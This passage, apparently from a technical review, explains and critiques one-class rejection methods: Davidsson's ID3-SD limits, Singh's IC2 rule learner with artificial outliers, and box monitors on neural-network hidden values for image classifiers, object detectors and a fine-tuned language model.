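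The later papers completely separate classifying an input from deciding whether to reject it. In the 1997 paper, Davidsson tested his two-step method with several discriminators for the first step and several characterisers for the second. He reports that the results strongly support using the two together. Davidsson (1999) presents the same approach in a journal article. A developer can then keep whichever classifier works best on the known classes and add a rejecter afterwards. If that classifier has no leaves, the limits are most naturally set for each whole class, so the old and new pennies lose the separate boxes that a tree can give them.

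The 1999 article also claims that its characterisation method can deal with dependencies among features, which separate ranges ignore. One standard way to do this, if the features are jointly normal, is to replace the box with an ellipse. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be a coin's thickness and weight, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and let ρ be their correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

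*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

and rejecting every coin with *D*² above 9.21 excludes 1% of members. Suppose ρ = 0.9, so that thicker coins are usually heavier. A coin two standard deviations above the mean on both features has *D*² = 4.2 and passes. One that is equally thick but two standard deviations too light has *D*² = 80 and fails, although it lies within both separate ranges at α = 0.01. The same kind of check would exclude the pebble that was too dense to be a lime.

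The ellipse takes more data to fit. With four features, it requires estimates of four means, four variances and six correlations, and the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of features. Its rejections are also harder to explain, because it can reject an input even when each measurement is within range.

The two steps can also run in the opposite order. In *An Integrated Characterization and Discrimination Scheme to Improve Learning Efficiency*, Gemello and Mana (1989) first build a rough description from positive examples alone, which already excludes most of the extreme negatives. They then refine it using only the near misses, the negative examples it still covers. They did this to save computation on large data sets, since the second step can ignore most of the negatives.

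In the trade magazine *Laser Focus World*, Hossfeld, Adamek and Eich describe a coin-inspection system that works in a similar order. To identify which of 13 countries issued a 2-euro coin, it takes 12 measurements from an image of the coin and keeps a country as a candidate only if all 12 are within that country's permitted intervals. A later step makes the final decision. This order suits classes whose ranges overlap, because several can remain candidates until the final decision.

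Davidsson's method builds the tree with ID3 before adding the limits, and this first step needs examples of at least two classes. The operator of a coin machine can easily supply them, having plenty of every coin the machine should accept. With only one class, ID3 has nothing to separate and produces a tree with a single leaf. The limits still work, but they form one box around the whole class, and the method cannot divide that box where the class has a gap.

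## A rule learner that uses positive examples only: IC2

IC2, the rule learner in Singh's 2005 report, uses only the members of a class to look for gaps in it. It describes the class by a set of rules, each giving a permitted range for one or more features, and rejects any object that satisfies none of the rules.

### Finding gaps in one feature

For each feature, IC2 takes the smallest and largest training values, *f*min and *f*max, and the standard deviation *s*. It then cuts the range into *k* intervals, where

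*k* = [(*f*max + *s*/2) − (*f*min − *s*/2)] / (σ*s*).

The numerator is the range widened by half a standard deviation at each end. Here σ is a "specificity factor" that starts at 1, unlike the σ in ID3-SD's limits, which was a standard deviation.

IC2 counts the examples in each interval, merges neighbouring intervals that contain examples, and discards the empty ones. In Singh's example, five intervals hold 4, 2, 0, 0 and 1 examples. IC2 merges the first two into one range, discards the third and fourth, and keeps the fifth as a separate range.

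This limits the effect of a stray example, such as a 9.6 cm grapefruit among the four training limes. The five diameters have a standard deviation of 2.19 cm, so *k* = (5.4 + 2.19)/2.19, or about 3.5. With three intervals, the cuts fall at 5.64 and 8.16 cm, and the intervals hold 4, 0 and 1 examples. The tennis ball (6.7 cm) and the billiard ball (5.7 cm) fall in the empty interval, so IC2 rejects both, whereas the tightest box would accept them. IC2 would still accept something the size of a grapefruit. Singh gives no rule for rounding *k*, and the choice changes the result. With four intervals, the one that holds the largest lime runs from 5.0 to 6.9 cm, so IC2 accepts the tennis ball.

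A learner that allows gaps needs an assumption about them, and IC2 in effect ignores gaps narrower than an interval. At σ = 1, an interval is roughly one standard deviation wide. Fifty values from a normal distribution span about 4.5 standard deviations on average, so a typical feature starts with five or six intervals.

### The specificity factor

In the printed formula, σ is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the number of intervals and doubles their width. However, Singh writes that the rules become more specific as σ increases, which would require narrower intervals.

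For example, the mixed pennies' thicknesses run from 1.47 to 1.70 mm with a standard deviation of 0.068 mm, and the gap between the old and new kinds is only about 0.03 mm. At σ = 1, *k* is 4.4. If IC2 sorts a few hundred pennies into four intervals, every interval contains some, so it keeps one range from 1.44 to 1.73 mm and accepts the 1.58 mm token.

At σ = 3, the printed formula gives *k* = 1.5, and IC2 will miss the gap whether this is rounded to one interval or two. If σ multiplies the fraction instead, *k* is 13, and the seventh interval, from 1.573 to 1.597 mm, contains no pennies. IC2 then has two ranges, about 1.46 to 1.57 mm and 1.60 to 1.71 mm, and rejects the token.

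A misplaced σ is the most likely explanation, because moving it makes the search behave as Singh describes. But it doesn't explain why Singh also writes that a feature with larger variation should have a more finely divided range, when the formula gives fewer intervals as the standard deviation increases relative to the range. Anyone re-implementing IC2 has to choose a version and can't tell from Singh's results which one produced them.

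### Combining features

To build rules on several features, IC2 takes the Cartesian product of their ranges, pairing every range on one feature with every range on the next. It keeps only the combinations that contain a training example. In Singh's example, two features have two ranges each, and one of the four combinations is empty, which leaves three rules.

Suppose a coin comes in two versions, one thin and heavy, the other thick and light. Thickness and weight then have two ranges each, and checking them separately would accept a coin that is thick and heavy. IC2 rejects such a coin because no training coin has that combination.

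However, IC2 merges intervals before it combines features. The diameters of a thousand limes fill one continuous range, and so do their weights, so combining them gives a single box, which accepts the dense pebble just as the tightest box did. IC2 can learn how two features vary together only if there is a gap in the values of each.

The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features with two ranges each have about a million combinations, and 50 training examples can cover at most 50 of them. A new member whose combination isn't covered causes a false alarm. Singh is concerned that the rules become too complex. The proposed remedy is a hybrid in which the user picks a few features to combine and IC2 checks the others one at a time.

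### Scoring rules without real negatives

Singh thinks a description that used every feature would be too specific to generalise, so IC2 chooses features by forward selection. It builds rules from each feature alone and keeps the feature whose rules score best. It then tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the best addition, and repeats. It stops when the score no longer rises, or when recall and precision both reach 100%. It can also raise σ during the search.

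Recall is the share of members that the rules accept. Precision is the share of accepted objects that are members. The score combines them:

score = (β + 1) / (β/recall + 1/precision).

At β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, known as the F1 score. A larger β favours recall and broader rules, and a smaller one favours precision. If recall is 90% and precision 60%, the score is 0.72 at β = 1, 0.77 at β = 2 and 0.68 at β = 0.5. IC2 measures recall and precision by tenfold cross-validation. It builds the rules from nine tenths of the members, tests them on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth.

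Precision can't be computed without non-members, so Singh scatters artificial points uniformly to stand in for them. This solution comes from Mitchell's *"Boosting" a Positive-Data-Only Learner* (2000), in which PolarC4.5 uses such points to place the splits of a decision tree (C4.5 is Quinlan's successor to ID3). The points give the tree a second class to separate from the members, so it can divide the members at the gaps between them.

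IC2 uses the points only to score rules it has already built. It sets its limits from the members alone, so an unlucky scatter of points can't shift a limit directly, though it can still change which features IC2 checks and how finely it divides them.

A rule that fills more of the space accepts more of these points, so the score is higher for rules that cover many members in little space. Singh doesn't say how far the points extend. If they stopped at the smallest and largest training values, any feature without gaps in its range would accept all of them, and only features with gaps could improve the precision.

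### Why uniform negatives lose force

If the accepted interval on every feature spans 60% of the artificial points' range, a uniformly distributed artificial point satisfies a rule on *d* features with probability 0.6^*d*. The last column of this table assumes equal numbers of members and artificial points, and a rule that accepts every member.

| Features in the rule | Uniform points accepted | Apparent precision |
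|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

With ten features, almost any rule looks precise. Shrinking every interval from 60% to 50% of its feature's range would cut the rule's volume by a factor of six but raise precision only from 99.4% to 99.9%. With 50 artificial points, an average of 0.3 would fall inside the rule with 60% intervals, so measured precision would usually be exactly 100%.

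As a result, forward selection stops early. Suppose each added feature excludes 2% of the remaining members, and β = 1. The score rises to 0.917 with six features and falls to 0.916 with a seventh. In a dataset with 20 features, IC2 would leave 14 unchecked and accept a non-member that was unusual only on those. Ordinary rule learners drop conditions for much the same reason, but in IC2 one of the two classes is random noise, which is easy to separate from almost anything.

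Generating ten times as many points would only move the best score in this example from six features to eleven. Khan and Madden cite an earlier warning that the number of artificial outliers needed can grow exponentially with the size of the feature space.

Tax and Duin (2001) observed the problem directly in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*. They used images that contained two textures and trained support vector data description (SVDD), which fits a sphere around the members, on 400 pixels of one texture. They generated 100,000 artificial outliers to tune it, then counted how many pixels of the other texture it accepted.

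With 160 features, almost none of the artificial outliers fell inside the description, so there was "almost no force" to tighten it, and it accepted 42% of the other texture. With 12 features and outliers scattered in a sphere, it accepted 5% of the artificial outliers and 16% of the other texture. With the same 12 features and the outliers scattered in a box instead, it accepted 0.01% of the artificial outliers and 51% of the other texture. It also rejected fewer members, 1.6% instead of 6.5%, but that gain is small compared with accepting 35 percentage points more of the other texture. A box has many corners far from the data, and outliers there are too easy to reject to be useful.

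Another of their images shows that uniform artificial outliers can mislead even when enough of them land inside. SVDD accepted only 10% of these outliers but 99% of the other texture, which formed a tight cluster within the region of the learned texture.

In *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) compared eleven ways of generating outliers on 16 datasets with 5 to 166 features. They trained or tuned support vector machines with each kind of outlier and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.65 when the test outliers were drawn uniformly from a box, but 0.21 when they were genuine. Support vector machines trained or tuned with uniform box outliers also did worse as the number of features grew, and this trend was stronger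 than for any other generator.

The most useful outliers for training came from a normal distribution fitted to each feature separately, which puts them close to the members. They averaged 0.47, compared with 0.26 for outliers from the uniform box. IC2 couldn't simply switch to them because, on any single feature, they are distributed much like the members. A range on one feature therefore accepts about the same share of both, and every feature looks equally useless at the first step of the search. These outliers could help only in identifying rules that exclude unusual combinations of feature values.

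### Results on flowers, wine and lung images

Singh tested IC2 on three datasets. Iris has 4 features. Wine has 13 features, which are chemical measurements of 178 wines of three types. The third dataset has 197 lung regions that radiologists labelled in computed tomography (CT) images. Each region is described by 20 numerical features and shows one of four disease patterns.

IC2 learned one class at a time. In each round, Singh trained it on nine tenths of the class and tested it on the remaining tenth plus all the objects of the other classes. Because the training data included none of the other classes, this is the right kind of test for a method meant to reject unfamiliar inputs.

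Singh re-implemented ID3-SD as PolarID3-SD, adding uniformly distributed negative examples so that it could learn from one class, and compared IC2 with it. The table gives the reported accuracies in per cent. The last column is the unweighted accuracy of a system that rejects everything, calculated from the class sizes.

| Class | PolarID3-SD | IC2 | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa | 93.5 ± 2.7 | 98.7 ± 1.2 | 95.2 |
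| Iris versicolor | 90.4 ± 1.9 | 89.3 ± 2.8 | 95.2 |
| Iris virginica | 79.3 ± 2.9 | 86.6 ± 3.7 | 95.2 |
| Wine type 1 | 89.5 ± 3.1 | 95.2 ± 1.1 | 95.3 |
| Wine type 2 | 92.9 ± 2.7 | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 93.8 |
| Wine type 3 | 88.2 ± 1.9 | 97.5 ± 2.1 | 96.4 |
| Lung: emphysema | 93.2 ± 1.3 | 99.8 ± 0.8 | 95.5 |
| Lung: honeycombing | 87.4 ± 2.4 | 94.7 ± 1.9 | 96.9 |
| Lung: ground-glass opacity | 83.7 ± 1.8 | 90.5 ± 2.2 | 95.9 |
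| Lung: consolidation | 95.9 ± 1.2 | 100 ± 0 | 98.4 |

IC2 scores higher than PolarID3-SD on nine of the ten classes. Singh doesn't define accuracy in the report, and the definition affects how much these scores show about rejection. An Iris test round has 5 members and 100 non-members. If every flower counts equally, a system that rejects all of them is 95.2% accurate (100 out of 105). By that measure, IC2 scores higher than such a system on only five of the ten classes, and PolarID3-SD on none.

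The setosa result suggests that Singh may have weighted the two groups when calculating accuracy. Under unweighted accuracy, any system that accepts no non-members scores at least 95.2% on Iris, however many members it rejects. Setosa petals are so short that PolarID3-SD's limits should exclude every flower of the other two species, yet it scored 93.5%. If Singh didn't weight the groups, the re-implementation failed on the easiest of the three Iris classes.

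If members and non-members each count for half of the score, rejecting everything gets only 50%, and IC2's figures look much better. But those figures still don't determine the miss rate, because an accuracy of 89.3% on versicolor could mean no false alarms and 21% misses, or the reverse.

A simpler baseline is available for versicolor from the Iris counts given earlier for ID3-SD. The smallest and largest values rejected 7 of 50 versicolor flowers and accepted 8 of the 100 others. This is about 92% accuracy if every flower counts equally and 89% if the groups do, so IC2's 89.3% is no real improvement on the tightest box under either definition. (Those counts used 49 or 50 training flowers, and Singh's rounds used 45.)

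The choice of α also put ID3-SD, the comparison method, at a disadvantage. Singh set α to 0.0001, which puts the limits 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. If one leaf holds all 50 versicolor flowers, limits that wide accept 23 of the 50 virginica. The limits at α = 0.05 accept only 2 virginica and reject 8 versicolor, for an accuracy of about 97% or 91%, depending on the definition. So at least part of IC2's lead may come from this very permissive setting.

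The perfect score on consolidation means no errors of either kind, however the score is defined, but it is based on 27 regions. If about 24 were used for training, a range from the smallest to the largest value would exclude 8% of new members on each feature. IC2 widens its ranges a little, but zero false alarms would still be surprising if it had checked many of the 20 features. Singh doesn't list the features IC2 chose or state how many patients the regions came from. If regions from one patient were in both the training and test sets, the task was easier than diagnosing a new patient.

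Singh also published IC2 as a conference paper in 2005 and planned further experiments, along with support for categorical features and missing values. No later use or independent test of IC2 appears to have been published. Others have since returned to readable one-class rules. The OC-Tree of Itani, Lecron and Fortemps (2020) is a decision tree for a single class that finds its intervals by kernel density estimation, which replaces the counts in fixed intervals with a smooth curve. The results therefore don't depend on where the interval edges fall, but someone still has to choose how smooth the curve should be. Itani and colleagues report that OC-Tree performs favourably against three established one-class methods, including the one-class support vector machine, and also applied it to medical diagnosis.

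## Ranges on a neural network's hidden values: the Outside the Box monitor

ID3-SD and IC2 set limits on features that people had chosen to measure, such as a coin's weight or a petal's length. An image classifier has no such list of features, and limits on single pixels exclude almost nothing. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead sets limits on values computed inside the classifier. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, which compute a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The monitor keeps limits on the neurons' values in one or more layers near the output, on the assumption that late layers produce similar values for images of the same class and different values for images of different classes.

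### Building the monitor

The developer needs a trained network and a set of labelled images, usually the ones that trained the network. The algorithm then takes three steps for each class:

1. Run the class's images through the network, discard any that the network misclassifies, and record the watched layer's values for the rest. With *d* neurons, each image gives a vector of *d* numbers.
2. Group the vectors into clusters.
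3. Draw the tightest box around each cluster.

Discarding the misclassified images isn't essential, but it reduced misses in the paper's experiments. If the network classifies a badly written 4 as a 9, the hidden values for that image are probably unusual for a 4 and would enlarge the box.

K-means clustering places *k* centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. The algorithm raises *k* until the sum of squared distances from vectors to centres falls by less than a fraction τ of its previous value. Suppose this sum falls from 100 to 60, then 45, then 42.5 as *k* goes from one to four, which are drops of 40%, 25% and 5.6%. The search stops at the 5.6% drop if τ = 0.07 and at the 25% drop if τ = 0.3. A smaller τ therefore gives more and smaller boxes.

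Clustering is optional, but Henzinger and colleagues found that it could make the monitor much more precise. It suits a class with separate groups, like the old and new pennies. ID3-SD separates such groups only if its tests against other classes happen to split them, and IC2 only if the gap shows up on a single feature. K-means needs neither condition, but it will also split a continuous group if that reduces the distances enough.

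Splitting the examples into more clusters leaves fewer in each box. As with the coins, a new member has a probability of 2/(*n* + 1) of falling outside the range of *n* examples on each neuron. Splitting 1,000 vectors into ten equal clusters raises this probability from 0.2% to 2%.

Drawing a box around *m* vectors takes O(*dm*) time, and checking a vector takes O(*d*) time. A box stores 2*d* numbers regardless of how many images were used to build it, and the developer can extend it with new images without keeping the old ones.

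### Checking a new image

At run time, the network predicts a class, and the monitor reads the watched layer's values from the same pass. The monitor accepts the prediction if the vector of these values lies in at least one box of the predicted class, and rejects it otherwise. Davidsson's two-step method also classifies the input before checking it.

The monitor accepts an image, even a novel one, only if it lands in a box of the class that the network picks. If the network labels an image a 3 but the image lands only in a box for the digit 5, the monitor rejects it.

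Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small network that has two inputs and two watched neurons. They give nine training examples from two classes, here called A and B.

| Class | Input | Watched values |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
| A | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| A | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) |
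| B | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) |
| B | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.27) |
| B | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.30) |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0.39) |

With one cluster per class, the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39.

For an input (*a*, *b*), all nine rows fit the formulas max(0, 0.8*b* − 0.2*a*) for the first neuron and 0.3*a* + 0.6*b* for the second, so we can use them to try other inputs. The input (0.3, 0.65) gives (0.46, 0.48), and the monitor accepts it if the network predicts A. The input (0.51, 0.60) is only 0.01 away from a training example, but the monitor rejects it because the second neuron's value is 0.513, just over the limit.

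The zeros in the table come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common final step in a neuron that discards information by replacing negative results with zero. If the formulas still hold a little further out, the input (1.0, 0) gives (0, 0.30), the same as the training input (0.8, 0.1), so no limits on this layer could distinguish the two inputs.

### What the two propositions guarantee

The paper's first proposition is that the monitor accepts the network's prediction for every image used to build the boxes. This holds by construction, because each image's vector of hidden values lies in a box of its own class.

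The second concerns boxes that have converged, meaning no further input from a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so any input it rejects does not belong to the predicted class.

This nearly restates the definition, so its value depends on whether boxes converge in practice. Some limits do converge, because a ReLU neuron can't go below zero and its lower limit is final once a training image produces a zero. Upper limits usually have no such stopping point. The theorem about the tightest box guarantees a low false-alarm rate after enough examples, but not a rate of zero.

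A rough calculation shows how far the monitor can be from convergence. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has about 6,000 training images per class. Henzinger and colleagues used a network for it with 40 neurons in the last hidden layer (the one before the output). With one box per class, the union bound puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 40 × 2/6,001, or about 1.3%. For a traffic-sign class with 900 images and 84 neurons, the bound is 19%. Splitting that class into three equal clusters raises the bound to 56%.

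Even these figures hold only if new images produce the same spread of values as the training images, which is doubtful when the network has fitted the training images closely. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the paper's networks classified 99% of training images correctly but only 71% to 95% of test images. A developer could avoid this mismatch by building the boxes from images that the network never trained on, which the method allows, although "Outside the Box" expects most users to reuse the training data.

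A warning can also be correct when the input belongs to a known class. For example, if cats and dogs are both known classes and the network labels a cat as a dog, the monitor should reject the label.

An accepted input may still be novel, whether or not the boxes have converged. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a novel input can fall inside a box, and suggest running a second detector in parallel. The monitor becomes more likely to miss novel inputs as the boxes converge, because each unusual member that widens a box also lets more non-members fall inside it.

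Being inside the box does establish something when the monitor is combined with a proof about the network. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a tutorial, describes a similar range monitor that other researchers developed independently at about the same time to help prove properties of networks too large to verify as a whole. An engineer assumes that one layer's values stay within a box and proves that, if they do, the layers after it never give some unsafe output. The monitor checks the assumption at run time. An accepted input might still belong to an unknown class, but it can't produce that unsafe output.

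### Enlarging the boxes and watching several layers

If the monitor raises a false alarm for a point just outside a box, the developer can enlarge the box. Henzinger and colleagues draw a line from the centre of the box to the rejected point, then compare the distance from the centre to the point with the distance from the centre to where the line crosses the border. For class A in the example, the second neuron's range is centred at 0.48 and extends 0.03 each way. The rejected value of 0.513 is 0.033 from the centre, so a 10% enlargement is just enough to accept it.

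On MNIST with five known and five novel classes, Outside the Box reports that enlarging the ranges by a factor of 0.09, presumably 9%, removed all false alarms while keeping detection as high as possible. This value was chosen from the results, so fresh digits might still cause some false alarms. In deployment, a developer could choose the factor using only held-out examples of the known classes.

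Enlarging a range by a percentage has no effect if its width is zero. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every image in a cluster, both its limits stay at zero whatever the percentage. The monitor then rejects an image if that neuron activates even slightly. The framework also allows a fixed margin at each limit, which avoids this.

The amount a box must be enlarged to accept an input could also serve as an anomaly score, which would give the box monitor a single threshold. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and comparing monitors, leaves the box monitor out of its AUROC table for lack of one.

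To monitor several layers, Outside the Box uses a separate monitor for each and accepts an image only if every monitor accepts it. The paper also considers joining the layers' values into one long vector, but the added dimensions would make clustering harder. With one box per class, the two options give identical results because a box checks each neuron separately. With several clusters per class, they differ because separate monitors accept an image that matches one cluster in one layer and a different cluster in the next.

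In a test on MNIST using the last three hidden layers, monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were correct. The last hidden layer was enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but combining layers worked better than any single layer when it had been trained on only a few. This is likely because a network needs few distinctions to separate two or three digits, so its last layer may keep little information that would distinguish a new digit.

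### Tests on digits, clothes, photographs and traffic signs

Outside the Box used four image datasets in its main experiments. For each dataset, it trained a network on the first *k* classes, built the monitor from the same training images, and ran the network and monitor on test images from all the classes. It varied *k* from two to one less than the total number of classes, and reported the traffic-sign results for up to 20 known classes.

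| Dataset | Classes | Neurons in last hidden layer | Network accuracy, training / test | Clustering time | Box-drawing time | Time to check all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 40 | 99% / 99% | 159 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 10 | 40 | 98–99% / 91–99% | 198 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 84 | 99% / 71–95% | 168 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
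| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 84 | 98–99% / 88–97% | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s |

The times are averages on a laptop. Checking took less than a millisecond per image even with several watched layers.

Henzinger and colleagues plot the detection and false-alarm rates as bar charts without giving the numbers, so this section can only compare the methods. They used τ = 0.07 for the first three datasets. The traffic sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to come close to converging, so they raised τ to 0.3 and enlarged every box by 10%.

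To simulate convergence, Outside the Box also extended the boxes with the known-class test images, then tested on those same images. False alarms disappeared, as the first proposition guarantees, so this result doesn't show how the monitor would perform on new images of the known classes. The effect on detection is more informative because the novel images weren't used to build the boxes. Detection often barely changed, which suggests that the boxes could be widened without letting in many more novel images.

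The detection scores count every wrong prediction as something to catch, including a known image with the wrong label, so a high score could come mostly from catching ordinary mistakes. For example, if the CIFAR-10 network knows nine classes and is 71% accurate, it mislabels about 2,600 of the 9,000 known test images, while only 1,000 test images are novel.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that developers should judge monitors by whether they catch the network's errors, not by whether they recognise unfamiliar data. Catching errors may be the better measure of safety. The paper's benchmark includes Outside the Box and tests monitors on novel classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network.

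### Comparisons with softmax thresholds and other shapes

The simplest competing method uses the network's own confidence. A softmax step turns the outputs into numbers that add up to one, and the system rejects an image if the largest number is below a threshold. Outside the Box tests thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, adjusted for the number of classes. With two classes, the largest number is always at least 0.5, so the 0.9 threshold becomes 0.95.

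Softmax thresholds did poorly when the network was trained on few classes, because its outputs for novel images resembled those for known images. In a plot for Fashion-MNIST with three known classes and one novel class, the network assigned nearly all its confidence to one class, or split it between two, for most novel images, as it did for known ones. Softmax thresholding is a special case of the box monitor, one that monitors the output layer and sets only a minimum for the predicted class's score. Combining the two methods gave no clear improvement.

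Another competing method, the Boolean abstraction of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019), records which ReLU neurons are active instead of their values. It ran out of memory on the 84-neuron layer. On MNIST, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run on one layer. The reported times for boxes on four layers are 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to run, but the build time evidently leaves out clustering, which took another 159 seconds. The boxes are faster to run, but not faster to build when clustering is included.

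Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons in place of boxes. A ball has the same radius in every direction, which makes it too coarse when some neurons vary much more than others. An octagon adds diagonal limits for every pair of neurons, such as a maximum for their sum or difference. These limits could exclude the pebble that was too dense to be a lime, but their number grows with the square of the number of neurons.

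Boxes on four layers detected more out-of-distribution inputs than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison is fair for time, but not for shape, because the boxes used three more layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) kept the box and divided its interior more finely.

### Box monitors for object detectors

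An object detector finds each object in an image, draws a frame around it and labels it. A self-driving car often encounters objects outside the detector's list of classes, and the detector may label some of them with confidence. *BAM* (2024) adapts the box monitor to Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, without retraining it or changing its architecture. The monitor clusters the values of 1,024 neurons with k-means and checks each detected object separately. It enlarges the boxes until they accept 95% of known objects, so the developer sets the false-alarm rate and then measures how many unknown objects the monitor misses.

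The usual measure for this is FPR95, the share of unknown objects that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that mistakes in the standard test images inflate it. Of 1,852 images that were supposed to contain no known objects, 104 contained at least one. These objects made up about 13% of everything the detectors found there, and a monitor that correctly accepted one was counted as wrongly accepting an unknown object. This raised FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for a detector of everyday objects and 5.6 points for one trained on driving scenes. Earlier results on these images, including those for the first box monitor for detectors, therefore make the methods look worse than they are.

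The known-object images had the opposite fault. About 17% of those in the driving dataset contained unlabelled unknown objects. If a developer enlarges the boxes until they accept 95% of everything in such images, the boxes grow partly to fit unknown objects.

Wu and colleagues built cleaner test sets and compared several monitors on YOLOv10, a faster detector. They had already fine-tuned the detector to ignore many unknown objects, so the table covers only the unknown objects it still reported. The figures are FPR95, and lower is better.

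| Known classes | Unknown objects | Boxes | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | near-OOD | 49% | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Everyday objects | far-OOD | 63% | 60% | 79% | 76% |
| Driving scenes | near-OOD | 78% | 70% | 76% | 87% |
| Driving scenes | far-OOD | 75% | 67% | 92% | 81% |

The nearest-neighbour method stores training vectors and scores an object by its distance to the closest ones. Wu and colleagues write that boxes and nearest neighbours consistently beat the other methods, but the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than boxes on near-OOD driving objects. The driving figures are based on small counts. Boxes accepted 104 of the 133 near-OOD objects, and nearest neighbours accepted 93. Accepting about three quarters of the unknown objects is a poor result for any safety monitor.

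Part of the difficulty came from odd-looking known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, because a monitor must widen its limits to accept 95% of known objects. Removing these outliers from the older test set cut FPR95 for boxes from 53% to 45%, but a deployed detector will still meet unusual birds, so 53% is more realistic. Wu and colleagues identified the outliers with a distance-based method related to the nearest-neighbour monitor, which may favour that monitor in the comparison.

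Fine-tuning reduced errors on near-OOD objects more than monitoring did. The original driving model labelled 701 of these objects as known ones. Adding a nearest-neighbour monitor cut this to 363, fine-tuning on about 2,000 images of similar-looking unknown objects cut it to 133, and doing both cut it to 80. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known objects by only about one percentage point, but unlike a box monitor, it requires suitable examples of non-members.

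### Language models and larger image networks

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses boxes to filter questions sent to a language model fine-tuned for one subject. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small added layers and leaves the original model unchanged. The monitor takes its features from these layers, clusters the training questions with k-means, and draws a box around each cluster. It rejects a question that falls outside every box. It widens each box according to how much the features vary within the cluster, as ID3-SD did with the standard deviation. An extra term in the fine-tuning loss keeps paraphrases of a question close together, so that rewording a legitimate question is less likely to move it outside the boxes.

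The most extensive recent test of the design is on image classifiers. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in the original monitor: it clusters in too many dimensions, it concentrates on a single fully connected layer, and it outputs only yes or no. Henzinger and colleagues did, however, monitor several layers. The 2026 version adds summaries of earlier layers, such as how much of the image activates each detector of a visual pattern. It uses some of these summaries for clustering and all of them for drawing the boxes.

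It also splits classes much more finely, into about as many clusters as the square root of the number of images. Each class in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images and so gets 22 clusters of about 23. A neuron's range learned from 23 examples excludes about 8% of new members, so a typical new member would break roughly 40 limits of its own box across the 512 neurons of the network's last hidden layer. The original strict rule would reject almost everything, so Yahiaoui and colleagues score an image by how many limits it breaks, or by how far it breaks them, using the box that fits it best.

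The table gives the AUROC for scores that count broken limits, beside two standard methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.778 | 0.803 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Boxes, last hidden layer only | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Boxes, with earlier layers | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
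| The same, weighted by class probability | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.800 |

Boxes on the last hidden layer detect OOD inputs about as well as nearest neighbours, without storing the training vectors. Adding boxes on earlier layers helps detect far-OOD images but makes near-OOD detection worse on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images share edges, colours and textures with the known classes, so boxes on early layers add mostly noise.

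Softmax has the highest near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, contrary to what the 2019 experiments might suggest. With 100 classes, many of them alike, the network often predicts a label with low confidence, which makes checking only the predicted class unreliable. The weighted version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each. With this change, the boxes score almost as high as softmax, perhaps because the average also reflects the network's uncertainty.

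The weighting helps more on ImageNet-1K, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It raises the far-OOD score from 0.918 to 0.951 and the near-OOD score from 0.755 to 0.786. SCALE, a method that adjusts the network's internal values before measuring its confidence, does better, at 0.965 and 0.814. On two transformers, a newer type of network, the weighted boxes have the best near-OOD scores of the methods tested, at 0.823 and 0.830, while the strongest alternatives score 0.801 and 0.790. SCALE had no published results for those networks.

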